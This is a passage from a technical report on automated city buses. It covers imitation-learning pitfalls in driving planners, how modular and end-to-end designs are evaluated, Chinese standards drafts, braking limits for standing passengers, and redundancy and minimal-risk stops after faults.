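Here ℓ is a penalty for each mismatch, for instance the squared distance between the planned path and the driver's. The formula has no term for collisions, so the model avoids the cyclist only because the recorded drivers did. A mismatch of 30 centimetres gets the same penalty whether it takes the bus towards the cyclist or away.

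### How small errors grow

Every sᵢ in the training data is a situation that a competent driver got into. If the model steers two degrees too far as the bus pulls out, after 10 metres the bus is 35 centimetres closer to the cyclist than in any recorded departure. The model has no example of what to do from there, so its next error is likely to be larger, which takes the bus further from the situations in the data.

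Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's, measured in situations that the expert encounters. Let a trip consist of T decisions, each with a cost between zero and one. If J is the expected total cost of a trip, then

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

The bound grows with the square of T because one error can lead to others. The model can make its first error at any of the T steps, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. On average about T/2 steps remain after the first error, so the total grows with ε × T × T/2. The published bound is looser, at ε × T². At ten decisions a second, a 20-second departure has 200 steps. If the model makes one error in 10,000 decisions and no error leads to another, the expected extra cost is 0.02, while the bound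 allows up to 4. Doubling the departure to 40 seconds raises the first figure to 0.04 and the second to 16.

This is a worst case, and a bus that drifts slightly off its line can often return to it. The bound also stops being informative for long trips. At the same error rate, it exceeds the number of decisions after about 17 minutes, and a round trip on Shenzhen's B888 takes about 65 minutes. Still, the bound explains why a low error rate on recorded driving gives so little assurance about a whole trip.

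The standard remedy is to collect data from the situations the model encounters when it drives. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a method for this called DAgger. The model drives, an expert marks the right action for each moment, and engineers add these corrections to the data and retrain the model, repeating the cycle many times. In a kart-racing video game, a model trained by ordinary imitation kept falling off the track even with more data, because the extra laps were so similar to the earlier ones. With DAgger, the model stopped falling off after 15 rounds of correction.

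With this method, the extra cost grows with uεT instead of εT², apart from a constant. Here ε is now the error rate in situations the models themselves reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the trip if the expert drives from then on. If an expert can quickly correct a mistake, u is small and the improvement is large. No later driving can undo knocking over a cyclist, so in that case u is large and the guarantee is much weaker.

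It would be too dangerous to let a partly trained bus drive among real cyclists to collect corrections. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), working at the American robotaxi company Waymo, altered recordings instead. In *ChauffeurNet*, they report that plain imitation was inadequate even with 30 million examples. They shifted the car sideways from its recorded position and trained the model to return smoothly, and they added penalties for simulated collisions and for leaving the road. For a bus, the equivalent would be to alter recorded departures so that they begin half a metre too close to the cyclist.

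Takeovers by safety officers are another source of corrections. When an officer steers away from a cyclist, the log records a human response to a situation that the software created. But officers intervene in only some of the software's errors, and often late. The log then records how the officer escaped from a bad position, when the model may need to learn what to do two seconds earlier.

### Learning a correlate of braking

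A model can also match human drivers for the wrong reasons. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a camera whose view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a model can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. In service, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so the model may never brake. De Haan et al. tested this idea in video games by adding the player's previous action to the screen. Models trained to imitate the player performed worse with this information than without it.

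A model trained on recordings of human bus drivers can learn to predict the driver's next action from the bus's current speed alone. Suppose a bus waits 30 seconds at a stop and the system records ten moments a second. The driver keeps the bus still in 299 of those 300 moments and moves off in one. A model that has learned "if stationary, stay stationary" is right 99.7 per cent of the time but never leaves the stop. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), after finding that models driving simulated cars stopped too often and then had trouble starting again. Bus recordings contain far more standing still than car recordings, so the risk is probably greater for buses.

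ChauffeurNet dealt with a related shortcut by withholding the car's past motion from half of the training examples, which forced the model to use the rest of the scene. A tester can look for these shortcuts by changing one cause at a time. If the bus waits for a cyclist, the tester runs the same situation without the cyclist. If the bus still waits, the model was responding to something else. The tester then restores the cyclist and changes the bus's speed history, which should make little difference to whether it is safe to go.

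An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a path or control commands, so the tester has to make these changes directly in the camera images and lidar points. In October 2026, the carmaker Chery and a partner company applied for a patent on one way to do this, according to 金融界 (2026) in *安徽开阳科技、奇瑞汽车申请端到端模型测试方法、装置及系统专利*. Their method starts with the full log of a real failure and uses a fault code to identify the element that mattered most. An image-generating model then produces new sensor data with the same road layout but that element changed. For a bus that failed to wait, this could mean replacing the cyclist with a faster electric scooter. The application claims to solve only part of the difficulty of testing end-to-end models, and an unrealistic scooter in the generated data would add another problem.

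### Scores on recorded data and closed-loop results

Comparing a learned planner's plans with recorded driving takes fewer resources than any other test. At each recorded moment, the tester measures how far the model's planned path is from the driver's, then moves on to the next recorded moment regardless of what the model planned. The model's errors therefore never accumulate as they do in a closed-loop test, where its actions change the situation it must plan for next.

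Suppose the recorded driver at the bus stop waited for a car to pass and left after seven seconds. A model that leaves after four seconds is 4.5 metres ahead of the recorded bus at seven seconds. A model that leaves after ten seconds is 4.5 metres behind it at ten seconds. Up to those times, both models have the same largest error, but the first has pulled out in front of the car and the second has made its passengers three seconds late.

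For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 driving models and tested them on recorded data and in simulation. Prediction error on the recorded data did not reliably predict how well a model drove in simulation, and two models with the same error could drive very differently. The data partly explain this. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhiqi Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that almost three quarters of a popular dataset consisted of driving straight ahead. A small network that received the car's own motion but no camera images scored about as well on that dataset as full driving models.

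*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports an even sharper contrast. It used nuPlan, which combines a collection of car journeys in four cities with a simulator in which other vehicles can react. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Score on recorded data | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 50 |
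| PDM-Open, learned, using only the lane centre and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| Simple rule for following the lane and keeping a distance | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, rule-based with learned corrections | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best score on recorded data, even though it received no information about other road users and so could not have waited for the cyclist. PDM-Closed works much like the planner at the bus stop. It generates 15 candidates from five target speeds and three sideways positions, simulates each for a few seconds and chooses the one with the best score. It also assumes that everyone else keeps a constant speed. PDM-Hybrid applies learned corrections only to the later part of the path, which made its driving more like a human's but did not improve its closed-loop score.

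These planners worked from accurate object lists, so the results don't show the effect of perception errors. They also depend on how realistically the simulated traffic reacts. *Bench2Drive* (2024), by Jia, Yang and colleagues, covers end-to-end models that work from simulated sensors. UniAD, a prominent end-to-end model, planned positions on average 0.73 metres from the expert's, against 1.70 metres for an older model called TCP. But in closed-loop driving, a version of TCP completed roughly twice as many routes as UniAD. Learned planners have improved since then and the rankings may have changed, but a supplier's score on recorded data is still not enough to show that its bus can leave a stop safely.

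### What each design lets a tester inspect

In a modular planner, prediction, candidate generation and selection are separate programs with readable outputs. If the bus pulls out in front of a car, a tester can find out whether the perception module missed the car, the prediction module forecast that it would slow, or the weights used for selection favoured going anyway. Engineers can also check some properties directly in the code, such as a ban on starting while a cyclist is alongside. The best argument for this design is that each check can support a specific claim in a safety case. Its weakness is that information can be lost between modules. For example, an object list that describes a cyclist as a box with a speed leaves out the glance over her shoulder that would tell a human driver she is about to move out.

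An end-to-end model can use that glance if it helped to predict what drivers did, which is the best argument for such models. Training adjusts the whole network towards good driving, so no engineer has to decide in advance which details matter. 计, 牛 and colleagues (2026) trace the move from modular systems to end-to-end models in their review *端到端自动驾驶*. A tester can observe an end-to-end model's inputs and outputs, but has much less to inspect in between than with a modular system. 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026), in a report on China's automated driving industry, list the poor interpretability of driving algorithms among the obstacles to wide commercial use. Their supporters included a carmaker and a chip company, so the criticism does not come only from outside the industry.

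Some end-to-end models also produce intermediate results. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) introduced UniAD, whose tracking, mapping, prediction and planning parts are trained together and each produce an output that people can read. These outputs help with diagnosis, but they are weaker evidence than a modular system's outputs because the network also passes on internal signals that people cannot read. For example, the screen may show a cyclist in the right place while the planned path depends on something else.

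In a third design, a learned planner proposes a path and a separate, rule-based program checks it. The emergency-braking monitor that Pan and colleagues simulated could serve as part of such a check. The best argument for this design is that testers have much less to prove, because they only need to show that the check catches dangerous proposals, not understand the learned planner. But if the check uses the same object list as the planner and the cyclist is missing from it, the planner will propose departing and the check will allow it. The check also needs a safe fallback when it rejects a path. At the stop, the bus can stay where it is, but halfway into the lane, a rejection may mean braking hard while passengers are standing.

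For a bus on a fixed route, the learned planner with a separate check looks like the most defensible choice at present, as long as the check has some independent sensing. It keeps part of the benefit of human driving data and gives testers rules to verify. A purely modular planner is even easier to inspect and may be good enough for a quiet loop. Anyone proposing an end-to-end model without a separate check would have to justify it almost entirely by its closed-loop record.

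### What Chinese bus suppliers have disclosed

Baidu has published the most detail. Its Apolong shuttles ran on the company's Apollo platform, and Fan and colleagues describe the Apollo planner of that period, which used separate steps and explicit cost functions. Their 2018 description doesn't show what Baidu's newer vehicles use.

WeRide describes its Robobus as detecting objects before planning, with a shortcut for obstacles that appear very close. This also looks more like a modular system with an added safety check than a single network. In 2025 WeRide and the German parts maker Bosch announced an end-to-end driver-assistance system, but it is for passenger cars, where a driver remains responsible.

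SenseTime, the supplier for B998, has the closest link to end-to-end research. Some of its staff helped develop UniAD, and the company has promoted a version for passenger cars. This does not show that any bus on a Chinese route runs on one end-to-end network. To find out, an operator should ask which parts of the software are learned, what can overrule them and whether the last update changed either.

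In June 2026, China's transport ministry and four other departments called for developing and testing large end-to-end driving models, as 第一财经 (2026) reported in *交通运输部等五部门：开展智能驾驶“端到端”大模型研发与测试*.

### The November 2026 drafts

On 10 November 2026 a subcommittee of China's national vehicle standards committee published six drafts on AI in vehicles, with comments due by 10 December. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online catalogue, lists their titles and legal status. One draft is a general guide to developing end-to-end models, and another is a guide to testing driving systems that use them. A third proposes technical requirements and test methods for AI-based driving systems more broadly. The other three cover information security, data security, and risk assessment and governance.

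The drafts would give end-to-end systems their own testing guide but not a compulsory test, because all six are "guiding technical documents", a category that creates no new conditions for approval. The mandatory safety standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. A separate draft, which would also be mandatory, covers tests of whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. These tests can treat every design alike because the tester only has to observe what the vehicle does, such as whether it gives way to a cyclist. They are less useful for finding out why it gave way, and so whether it would do so again in different light or with a different cyclist.

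A useful guide for end-to-end buses would call for closed-loop results on the intended route and tests that change one cause at a time. It would also cover retraining. In a modular system, engineers who correct the prediction of cyclists can focus their tests on that module and the parts that use its output. Retraining an end-to-end model to fix its behaviour at one stop can change its behaviour at every other stop, so the whole route needs testing again. Chongqing's new regulations, in force since 1 November 2026, require adequate validation of software upgrades, which leaves open how much testing a retrained network needs.

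陈, 李 and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at the industry ministry's equipment development centre, had already argued for assessment that continues after launch. *应用人工智能技术的自动驾驶系统安全测评方法研究* proposes a method for AI-based driving systems that covers design and development, then testing, then deployment and operation, with continuing risk assessment. On a bus route, the last stage could include regularly reviewing trips in which the safety officer took over or another driver had to brake sharply. Engineers could turn each case into a closed-loop test and run it on every later version of the software.

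## Action: steering and braking with standing passengers

In the action stage, control software turns the planned path and speed into a steering angle, motor power and brake pressure. Its main job in a robotaxi is to follow the plan accurately. In a bus, it also has to avoid knocking over standing passengers.

### From the plan to the wheels

In a feedback loop, the software measures the bus's speed and position many times a second, compares them with the plan and corrects the difference. If the planned speed is 20 km/h and the bus is travelling at 21.8 km/h, it is 0.5 m/s too fast. With a gain k of 1 per second, the software adds 0.5 m/s² of braking to whatever the plan already includes. For steering, the software starts with the angle needed to follow the planned curve, then adds corrections for the bus's distance from the planned path and the difference between its heading and the path's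 direction.

Brakes and steering motors respond late, so each correction acts on an error that has since changed. If e is the speed error and τ the delay, the simplest loop follows

de/dt = −k × e(t − τ)

The error dies away smoothly as long as kτ stays below about 0.37. Above that, the speed overshoots and swings back, and above about 1.57 the swings grow. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, k has to stay below about 0.9 per second to avoid this overshoot. For a planned stop, the software can compensate for the delay by sending its command 0.4 seconds early, but it can't do that when a child unexpectedly steps off the kerb.

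Air brakes, common on larger buses, can jolt passengers more when released than when applied. *Bus Safety Standard* (Dodd, Knight and colleagues, 2022), a study for London's transport authority, explains that air pressure takes longer to build up in a brake than to escape. In one recorded stop, the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) reached 25 m/s³ as the driver braked hard and 48 m/s³ as the driver released the brakes. To stop smoothly, the software needs to ease off the brakes just before the wheels stop turning.

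The load also affects how sharply a bus slows. Suppose an 8.5-metre bus weighs 8 tonnes empty and 10.6 tonnes with 40 people on board. The brake force that slows the full bus at 2 m/s² slows the empty one at 2.65 m/s². Feedback corrects the difference, but only after the jolt has begun. The software can do better by estimating the mass each time the bus pulls away, using the motor's force and the resulting acceleration and allowing for the slope.

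### Turning, docking and doors

If a bus's front axle is R metres from the centre of a steady turn and its axles are L metres apart, its rear axle cuts inside by

R − √(R² − L²)

When a bus turns, its rear axle follows a tighter path than its front axle. If the front axle follows a curve with a radius of 10 metres, the rear axle runs 1.07 metres inside that curve on a bus with 4.5 metres between its axles. With 3.5 metres between the axles, as a minibus might have, the difference is 0.63 metres. The planner has to leave this much extra room on the inside of the turn, where a cyclist may be waiting.

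The tail swings the other way. If the longer bus is 2.4 metres wide and has two metres of bodywork behind its rear axle, pulling out from a stop on the same tight turn moves its rear corner about 20 centimetres towards the pavement. A bus docked 10 centimetres from the kerb would sweep its tail over the edge of the pavement, where people stand. Doubling the rear axle's turning radius roughly halves the swing, but the bus then needs more clear road ahead.

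Speed through a bend also affects the passengers, because sideways acceleration is v²/R, where v is the bus's speed and R is the bend's radius. At 20 km/h on a bend with a 10-metre radius, this is 3.1 m/s². To keep it below 1 m/s², the bus must slow to about 11 km/h.

Docking needs a long, straight approach. A bus angled two degrees towards the kerb moves 3.5 centimetres sideways per metre travelled, so closing a 20-centimetre gap takes nearly six metres, plus the distance needed to straighten up. A van parked just before the shelter can block this approach and leave a gap too wide for a wheelchair user. *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?* (Martelaro, Fox and colleagues, 2022) mentions American plans for full-size automated buses with precision docking, including in Hamden, Connecticut.

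The software should open the doors only when the wheels are still and the brakes are holding. *On Safety of Passengers Entering a Bus Rapid Transit System* (2023) allows a bus to leave a stop only if nobody else is waiting to board, the bus is full or its scheduled departure time has come. An automated city bus also needs to confirm that nobody is caught in the doors and, ideally, that everyone is seated or holding on to something. *Human Response to Longitudinal Perturbations of Standing Passengers on Public Transport* (Krašna, Keller and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that falls as a bus pulls away typically happen to people who have just boarded and are trying to sit down, particularly women and people over 65. Waiting five more seconds at each of six stops would add only half a minute to a trip. At present a safety officer can look round the bus before it leaves, but without one, interior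 cameras would have to be used to check on passengers.

### When a standing passenger starts to tip

When a bus brakes, its floor slows down but the passenger's body tends to keep moving. Treat a passenger facing forward as a rigid block of mass m, with its centre of mass at height h and its toes a distance b ahead of that centre. Braking at a rate a has the effect of a forward force ma acting at height h, which tips the block about its toes. Gravity resists with a turning effect of mgb. The block starts to tip when

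a > g × b/h

If a standing passenger's centre of mass is 1 metre high and has 0.15 metres of support ahead of it, the threshold for tipping forward under braking is 9.8 × 0.15, or about 1.5 m/s². The passenger's weight cancels out, so a heavy adult is no steadier than a light one of the same proportions.

Real passengers can grip something. By the same calculation, a 70 kg person holding a pole 1.2 metres above the floor would need to pull with about 150 newtons to stay upright at 4 m/s², roughly the weight of a 15 kg suitcase. Many adults could manage that if they were ready, but someone holding a phone or a child might not. Passengers can also step to shift their support, if there is room.

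Both responses take time, which is why jerk matters. According to research reviewed by Dodd and colleagues, muscles need at least 0.12 seconds to react, and larger movements such as a step take about a second. In an experiment by de Graaf and van Weperen, which they also describe, ten people stood unsupported on a treadmill that accelerated at 1 m/s². People kept their balance in 65 per cent of cases when the jerk was 1 m/s³, but in only 2.5 per cent when it was 10 m/s³. The peak acceleration was the same at both levels of jerk and well below the tipping estimate.

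### What volunteers could withstand

Krašna and colleagues put 24 healthy volunteers, with an average age of 34, on a moving platform that imitated a bus braking and pulling away. The volunteers stood with their feet hip-width apart, without holding on to anything. A harness caught anyone who travelled more than about 1.3 metres. The table lists the results by the direction a passenger would face on a real bus.

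| Movement | Peak, and time to reach it | Took a step, facing forward / back | Harness caught them, facing forward / back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 1.0 m/s² in 4.4 s | 96% / 57% | 9% / 4% |
| Firmer braking | 2.5 m/s² in 2.2 s | 100% / 100% | 11% / 0% |
| Pulling away | 1.5 m/s² in 0.4 s | 100% / 100% | 21% / 21% |
| Pulling away hard | 3.0 m/s² in 0.8 s | 100% / 100% | 75% / 88% |

The harness figures for firmer braking cover only the 2.2 seconds when the braking force was building up. Just afterwards, the harness caught people in another 44 per cent of trials when they faced forward and 24 per cent when they faced backward. Six volunteers skipped the more severe tests for safety reasons, so the results probably understate the danger even for this young group.

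Nearly everyone facing forward took a step at 1.0 m/s², although by the rigid-block estimate they could have stood still. People evidently step before they reach the limit of the support their feet give them. The estimate also predicts that passengers facing backwards will do worse under braking, because feet extend less far behind the ankle than in front of it. In the tests, volunteers facing backwards did better. The estimate helps explain why ordinary braking can unbalance someone, but it is not useful for setting a braking limit.

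Xu, Silvano and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Characterizing Types of Balance Recovery Strategies Among Females and Males*, studied video of the same volunteers. Ten of them, including the five who scored highest for recovering their balance, took a long step and held it, with the front knee bent and the back leg stretched. Most of the others kept taking short steps and often fell into the harness. Passengers on a crowded bus may not have room for the long step.

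Krašna and colleagues suggest keeping braking below 1.0 m/s² and acceleration below 1.5 m/s² as a starting point, and expect lower limits for the full range of passengers. Xu and colleagues cite other research that recommends limits of 1.0 m/s² for people without support and 2.0 m/s² for those using handrails. Neither team tested sideways forces.

Sitting down helps but does not remove the problem. For *Kinematic analysis of an unrestrained passenger in an autonomous vehicle*, researchers in Madrid seated 18 healthy volunteers, aged 22 to 54, facing forward without belts in an EZ10, a small driverless shuttle. They programmed it to brake at 4 m/s² without warning. On average, the volunteers' upper bodies reached their furthest point forward after 1.7 seconds, then swung back and hit the seat. This rebound, after the shuttle had stopped, put the strongest force on the neck, but the highest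 score on a standard measure of neck injury risk was 1.63, well below the injury threshold of 15.

Those volunteers began with their backs against the seat. Dodd and colleagues cite research in which people began to slide off forward-facing seats at 2.45 m/s² and off side-facing ones at 1.4 m/s². In the mathematical model from *Passenger Simulation to Determine Safety Limits During Emergency Decelerations* (2002), older women were the most easily endangered of the seated passengers without belts. Shuttles with benches along the walls therefore need gentler braking than the Madrid result suggests, especially if they serve elderly passengers.

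### How passengers get hurt on ordinary buses

According to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, only about 0.3 to 0.5 passengers per million kilometres fall in non-crash incidents on ordinary buses and other public transport. To find out when braking causes these falls, Dodd and colleagues collected footage of 301 incidents on London buses. For the 238 newer incidents, they recorded what all 3,190 people on board were doing.

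| Passenger | On board | Injured | Share injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seated normally | 2,787 | 78 | 2.8% |
| Seated out of position, such as sideways | 50 | 7 | 14.0% |
| Standing | 261 | 35 | 13.4% |
| Walking | 66 | 14 | 21.2% |
| Sitting down or getting up | 26 | 8 | 30.8% |

These shares apply only to incidents in which somebody fell, not to all braking. Standing passengers were nearly five times as likely to be hurt as those seated normally, but more than half of the injured had been seated normally because most passengers were seated that way.

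Dodd and colleagues also fitted recorders to 50 London buses, which covered 1.1 million kilometres and slowed down more than 12 million times. About half of these decelerations exceeded the 1.0 m/s² that Krašna and colleagues suggest as a limit, so most passengers evidently cope with more than that, presumably by holding on. The injuries come mainly from hard braking. In an earlier analysis of London footage, almost three quarters of falls happened at 5 m/s² or more, and only about 6 per cent between 1 and 2 m/s². The laboratory limits are therefore sensible targets for routine driving, but exceeding them occasionally is much less dangerous than a single emergency stop.

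### Emergency braking rules and shuttle braking

China's industry ministry is revising its standard for automatic emergency braking on heavy vehicles. The draft of 31 March 2026, 重型汽车自动紧急制动系统技术要求及试验方法, requires a peak deceleration of at least 4.0 m/s². A vehicle travelling at 20 km/h must avoid a child crossing at 5 km/h. At 40 km/h, it may still hit the child at up to 29 km/h. Testers run the vehicle fully loaded and nearly empty. They also check for false braking, for instance when the vehicle passes between parked cars or follows a bend past a stationary pedestrian.

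The draft excludes buses with standing areas, such as Guangzhou's 8.5-metre buses, so their operator has to find another basis for deciding how hard they may brake. Extending the draft unchanged to these buses would be a mistake, because it allows a brief burst of braking above 4 m/s² to warn the driver. That could knock over a standing passenger before any emergency stop had begun.

London, by contrast, has required automatic emergency braking on new buses from 2024, including those that carry standing passengers. Dodd and colleagues compared versions of the system in a model of the whole fleet. The model predicted that braking at up to 9 m/s² would prevent about 2.4 deaths and 30 serious injuries a year, compared with 2.0 and 29 if braking were capped at 5 m/s². The stronger system would leave people on the bus slightly worse off overall, but people outside would benefit much more. This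 supports braking as hard as necessary when a pedestrian really is in the way. But the prediction assumes that a human driver does nearly all the braking and that the system brakes without cause no more than once in 600,000 kilometres.

Shuttles have not met those conditions. London drivers reached 4 m/s² only about once every 300 kilometres, whereas the Madrid researchers chose it as a cautious setting for a single emergency stop. EasyMile, the French company behind the EZ10, says its shuttles stop suddenly by design when they detect a safety risk, according to the technology website Digital Trends. An EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, threw a seated passenger to the floor when it stopped from 11 km/h, according to the AI Incident Database. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* reports that an emergency stop slightly injured a standing passenger who was gripping a support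 ring, so holding on is evidently not enough protection when a shuttle brakes hard without warning.

### Protecting passengers, and what it costs

Lowering speed is the most effective way to ease the conflict between protecting pedestrians and protecting standing passengers. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and the brakes take half a second to respond. From 40 km/h, the bus has to brake at 4.3 m/s² to stop in time. From 30 km/h it needs 2.2 m/s², and from 20 km/h only 0.9 m/s², which is within the laboratory limit. However, driving the 5.44 kilometres of Shenzhen's B998 at 20 km/h instead of 40 would take eight minutes longer, and the operator would need more buses to keep the same interval between them. Slowing down only for a 50-metre row of parked vans would add about five seconds, so lower limits at particular places are much easier to justify than a low limit along the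 whole route.

Braking earlier and more gently works when the software can detect a hazard early. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes the shortest distance in which a vehicle can stop from the distance it needs to stop comfortably. A bus approaching a blind spot can slow until its comfortable stopping distance is no longer than the stretch of road its sensors can see. It will then often slow for people who never appear, which lengthens the trip and may irritate the drivers behind.

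Braking gently at first would give passengers a second to grab a pole, but if the hazard is close, the bus must then brake much harder. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, a bus travelling at 30 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² for the first second must then brake at 1.2 m/s² to stop in time, almost the same as if it had braked evenly throughout. At 15 metres, it must brake at 3.8 m/s² after the gentle start, compared with 2.3 m/s² for even braking.

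Limiting jerk involves the same trade-off. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes braking from speed v in which deceleration rises at a constant jerk j until it reaches a, then stays there. This adds roughly va/2j to the stopping distance compared with full braking from the start. From 40 km/h, building up to 5 m/s² at a jerk of 15 m/s³ adds about two metres. At 3 m/s³, a limit that Dodd and colleagues found in older research on standing passengers, it adds about nine metres. The software should therefore limit jerk during routine stops but allow emergency braking to override the limit.

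Seat belts would hold seated passengers in place during a hard stop, including those on side-facing benches, but they don't protect anyone standing or walking to a seat. Passengers also need time to fasten them, which is a nuisance on a ride of one or two stops, and someone has to check that they are fastened. Belts make the most sense on small shuttles that make few stops or carry frail passengers.

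Seated-only service removes the group at higher risk, but the London figures suggest that its benefit is limited. If the standing passengers in those incidents had faced the same risk as people seated normally, there would have been about 28 fewer injuries out of 142. Keeping the bus still until everyone had sat down, and asking passengers to stay seated until it stopped, could have prevented up to 19 more, bringing the total reduction to as much as a third. Seated-only service also reduces capacity. Guangzhou's new bus has 20 seats, so the 21st passenger would have to wait for another bus, which at present needs another paid safety officer. This matters little for a nine-seat minibus, but on a busy city route it would defeat much of the purpose of buying a larger vehicle.

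Reducing false stops protects passengers without slowing the bus or leaving anyone behind. London's limit of one false stop per 600,000 kilometres would have allowed Guangzhou's automated fleet about four in the 2.35 million kilometres it had covered by October 2025. However, engineers could meet such a limit by accepting many more missed hazards, as *Vision Zero* notes they do for emergency braking in cars. That is tolerable when a driver is watching the road, but on an automated bus the same software may be the only safeguard against hitting a pedestrian.

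A bus can avoid some false stops without that sacrifice, because not every problem calls for full braking. If it loses its satellite signal, as the shuttle for vulnerable passengers did, it can slow at 1 m/s², provided its other sensors show a clear road and it can still follow the lane. It can reserve emergency braking for obstacles it is about to hit.

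## Faults and the minimal-risk stop

A bus that loses its satellite signal can often slow down gently and keep driving. If its main computer, steering or power supply fails, it must switch to a backup within a fraction of a second, and then usually has to stop.

### From the fault to the backup

Suppose the main computer freezes while a bus is travelling at 40 km/h. It normally sends a backup computer a short signal every 20 milliseconds, and the backup takes over after five missed signals. By then the bus has travelled 1.1 metres without new commands. The backup can start braking at once if the main computer has been sending it an up-to-date path to a safe stop along with each signal.

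A computer that keeps running but produces wrong results is harder to detect than one that has stopped, because its signals still arrive on time. Comparing the results of two computers reveals that one is wrong, but not which one. A third computer allows a majority vote. With only two, the cautious response to a serious disagreement is to stop the bus, so a stricter comparison causes more unnecessary stops.

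Air-braked buses usually have spring brakes that engage when the air pressure drops, so a leak stops the bus, though perhaps abruptly enough to throw standing passengers. Steering has no equivalent fail-safe, and a bus that cannot steer goes wherever its wheels point. It therefore needs a second steering motor with its own power supply. This backup supply also has to keep the hazard lights and doors working after the bus has stopped.

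In *上海市无驾驶（安全）员智能网联汽车测试技术方案*, Shanghai's industry, transport and police authorities set requirements in 2023 for testing Level 4 vehicles with nobody on board to take over. The system had to check itself continuously for failures in perception, decision, action and power supply. Depending on the fault, it could continue with reduced functions, switch to an independent backup, call on a remote operator or make a minimal-risk stop. Developers who relied on a backup had to explain how the system switched to it and checked that it was working.

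Testers then disabled parts of a moving vehicle on a closed track by injecting faults or physically disconnecting components. The vehicle had to pass each scenario ten times out of ten without hitting anything or leaving the road. This is a good way to find design errors, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. A backup that failed to take over one time in ten would still have a 35 per cent chance of passing all ten runs.

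### What redundancy buys

Redundancy means having a second channel, such as another computer with its own power supply, that can do the same job. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. But some failures have a cause that strikes both channels. If p is the chance that one channel fails in an hour and β is the share of its failures that also disable the other, then

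p(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 1 per cent, the first term is one in a million and the second is about a hundred times smaller. Two channels are then about 100 times better than one, instead of 10,000 times. The table shows the result for a fleet of 50 buses, the number Guangzhou had in October 2025, if each runs eight hours a day.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the function in an hour | Average interval across the fleet |
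|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | 25 days |
| Two channels, independent | 1 in 100 million | 685 years |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 1 million | 7 years |
| Three channels, 1% of failures shared by all | About 1 in 1 million | 7 years |
| Two independent channels, backup checked monthly | About 1 in 830,000 | 6 years |

A third channel hardly helps, because the shared failures disable it too. Halving the shared failures would nearly double the interval.

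The last row covers undetected failures of the backup. Thirty days of service is 240 hours, so a backup that breaks at a random moment stays broken for an average of 120 hours before the next check. There is a 1.2 per cent chance that the backup has already failed when the main channel fails. This adds slightly more risk than the shared failures do, and checking the backup before each day's service removes most of it.

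Shenzhen's B888 buses have full redundancy in sensors, computers, electronically controlled chassis and algorithms, according to Awan's account of the launch. An estimate of β, the fraction of failures that affect duplicated parts together, would be more useful than this list of duplicated parts. But β is much harder to estimate, because shared failures are rare and engineers often discover the shared cause only afterwards.

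### Causes that strike both channels

Two computers running the same software will produce the same error when they receive the same data. Using different software in the backup helps, particularly if it only has to stop the bus, but two teams working from the same faulty specification can still make the same error. A map that puts a kerb half a metre from its true position introduces that error into every program that relies on it. Two power supplies may share a connector, and two mobile connections from different companies may use the same mast. Heavy rain degrades cameras and lidars together.

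Most of these causes can also disable many vehicles at once. In late 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stalled some of Waymo's robotaxis during rides and stranded their passengers (The Edge Singapore, 2026). Backup batteries would not have helped, because the cars already ran on their own batteries. Tongxiang's buses receive traffic-light data over a network, and a network failure could cause a similar problem unless the buses could fall back on their cameras or stop before the junction.

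Regulation can also cause many vehicles to stop at once. Shanghai's latest testing rules require vehicles to send data continuously to a city platform, and operators must suspend activities if transmission is interrupted, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. A platform outage could therefore affect every vehicle under test in the city. Operators should let each bus finish its trip or continue to a suitable stop, since a bus can still drive without the data link.

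### Choosing where to stop

The quickest stop is straight ahead in the lane. It relies least on the damaged system and may be the only option if perception has failed completely, but it leaves a stationary bus where other drivers do not expect one.

The danger of a stopped bus depends heavily on the speed of the traffic behind it. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 km/h on a city street, but 74 metres from 80 km/h on an expressway. If a lorry changes lanes and reveals a stopped bus 50 metres ahead, the city driver stops about 23 metres short of it, while the expressway driver hits it at roughly 60 km/h.

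If a bus stops on tram tracks, the tram behind cannot steer around it and probably has standing passengers of its own. A bus stopped at a junction blocks crossing traffic, hides pedestrians from drivers and may block an ambulance.

Stopping before a junction can conflict with braking gently. Suppose a fault occurs when an 8.5-metre bus is travelling at 30 km/h, 15 metres from a junction that is 25 metres across. Braking at 1 m/s² takes 35 metres and leaves the bus inside the junction. To stop before the junction, it has to brake at 2.3 m/s², which would unbalance people who are not holding on. To clear the junction at a steady speed, it needs another 5.8 seconds of working perception and steering, which a backup that can only brake in a straight line cannot provide.

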